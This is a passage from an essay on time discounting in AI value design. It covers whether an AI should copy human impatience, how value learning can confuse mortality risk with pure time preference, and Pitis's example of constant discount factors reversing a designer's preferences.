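This is convincing for risk and ignorance, and Ben's refusal of the treatment shows why. The participant's other examples are weaker. He ridiculed the idea of making a weather computer look less far ahead to match ordinary people's short-sightedness, but someone who cares less about next summer can still want an accurate forecast of it. He also blamed discounting for governments that look no further than the next election, although politicians may do that to keep their jobs, whatever they or the voters ultimately value.

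His opponent wanted an AI to work out its values from human values. He argued that if people ultimately care more about the near future, an AI that serves them should too, and that its designers shouldn't fix its discount rate in advance, especially not at exactly zero. He expected the right rate to change over time, partly because people may live longer.

This last point weakens his case. If people become more patient because they live longer, at least some of their impatience was a response to the risk of death. An AI that knew about the longer lifespans would make the same adjustment without any discount in its ultimate values. To support his conclusion, he needs to show that some impatience would remain even if people were certain to survive.

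An AI that learned its values by watching people could easily mistake a discount that comes from beliefs about risk for one in their ultimate values. Suppose a woman has a pure time preference of 1% a year and a dangerous job with a 4% yearly risk of death. She behaves as if she discounted at about 5%. If a program that manages her savings copies the 5% as her ultimate preference and then also accounts for the risk, it will discount her future by about 8.8% a year. If she moves to a job with almost no risk, it will still discount at 5% instead of 1%.

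A constant discount may not fit a designer's preferences. Pitis imagines an agent that will walk along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path, and can jump down but can't climb back up. The designer values staying on the high path at 50 units, the middle path at 0 and the low path at 100. Pitis also gives values to the routes that involve a jump, and looks for rewards that fit the best choices. With a discount factor of 0.9, those rewards imply that staying on the high path is worth −30 and staying on the middle path −20, which reverses the designer's preference between the two. He shows that no other constant factor avoids the reversal. A designer who relies on a constant rate may therefore build an agent that ranks some outcomes wrongly.

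The opponent was right that a discount rate of zero is also a choice of values. An AI can discover that a disease is dangerous or that a forecast is unreliable, but it can't learn from these facts whether a pain next year is as bad as an equal pain today. A designer who leaves out the discount and has the AI add up utility across time makes it count the two pains equally, whether or not the designer meant to.

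Whether a zero discount is a good choice depends partly on whose future the AI affects. When it makes decisions for a whole population, the argument from impartiality gives its designer a reason to count later people's welfare in full, even if most people now alive would prefer a discount. That argument doesn't apply to a program that helps one woman plan her retirement. Its designer could ask her how much she would care about a later year if she were certain to live to see it, and account for her risk of death in the program's forecasts.
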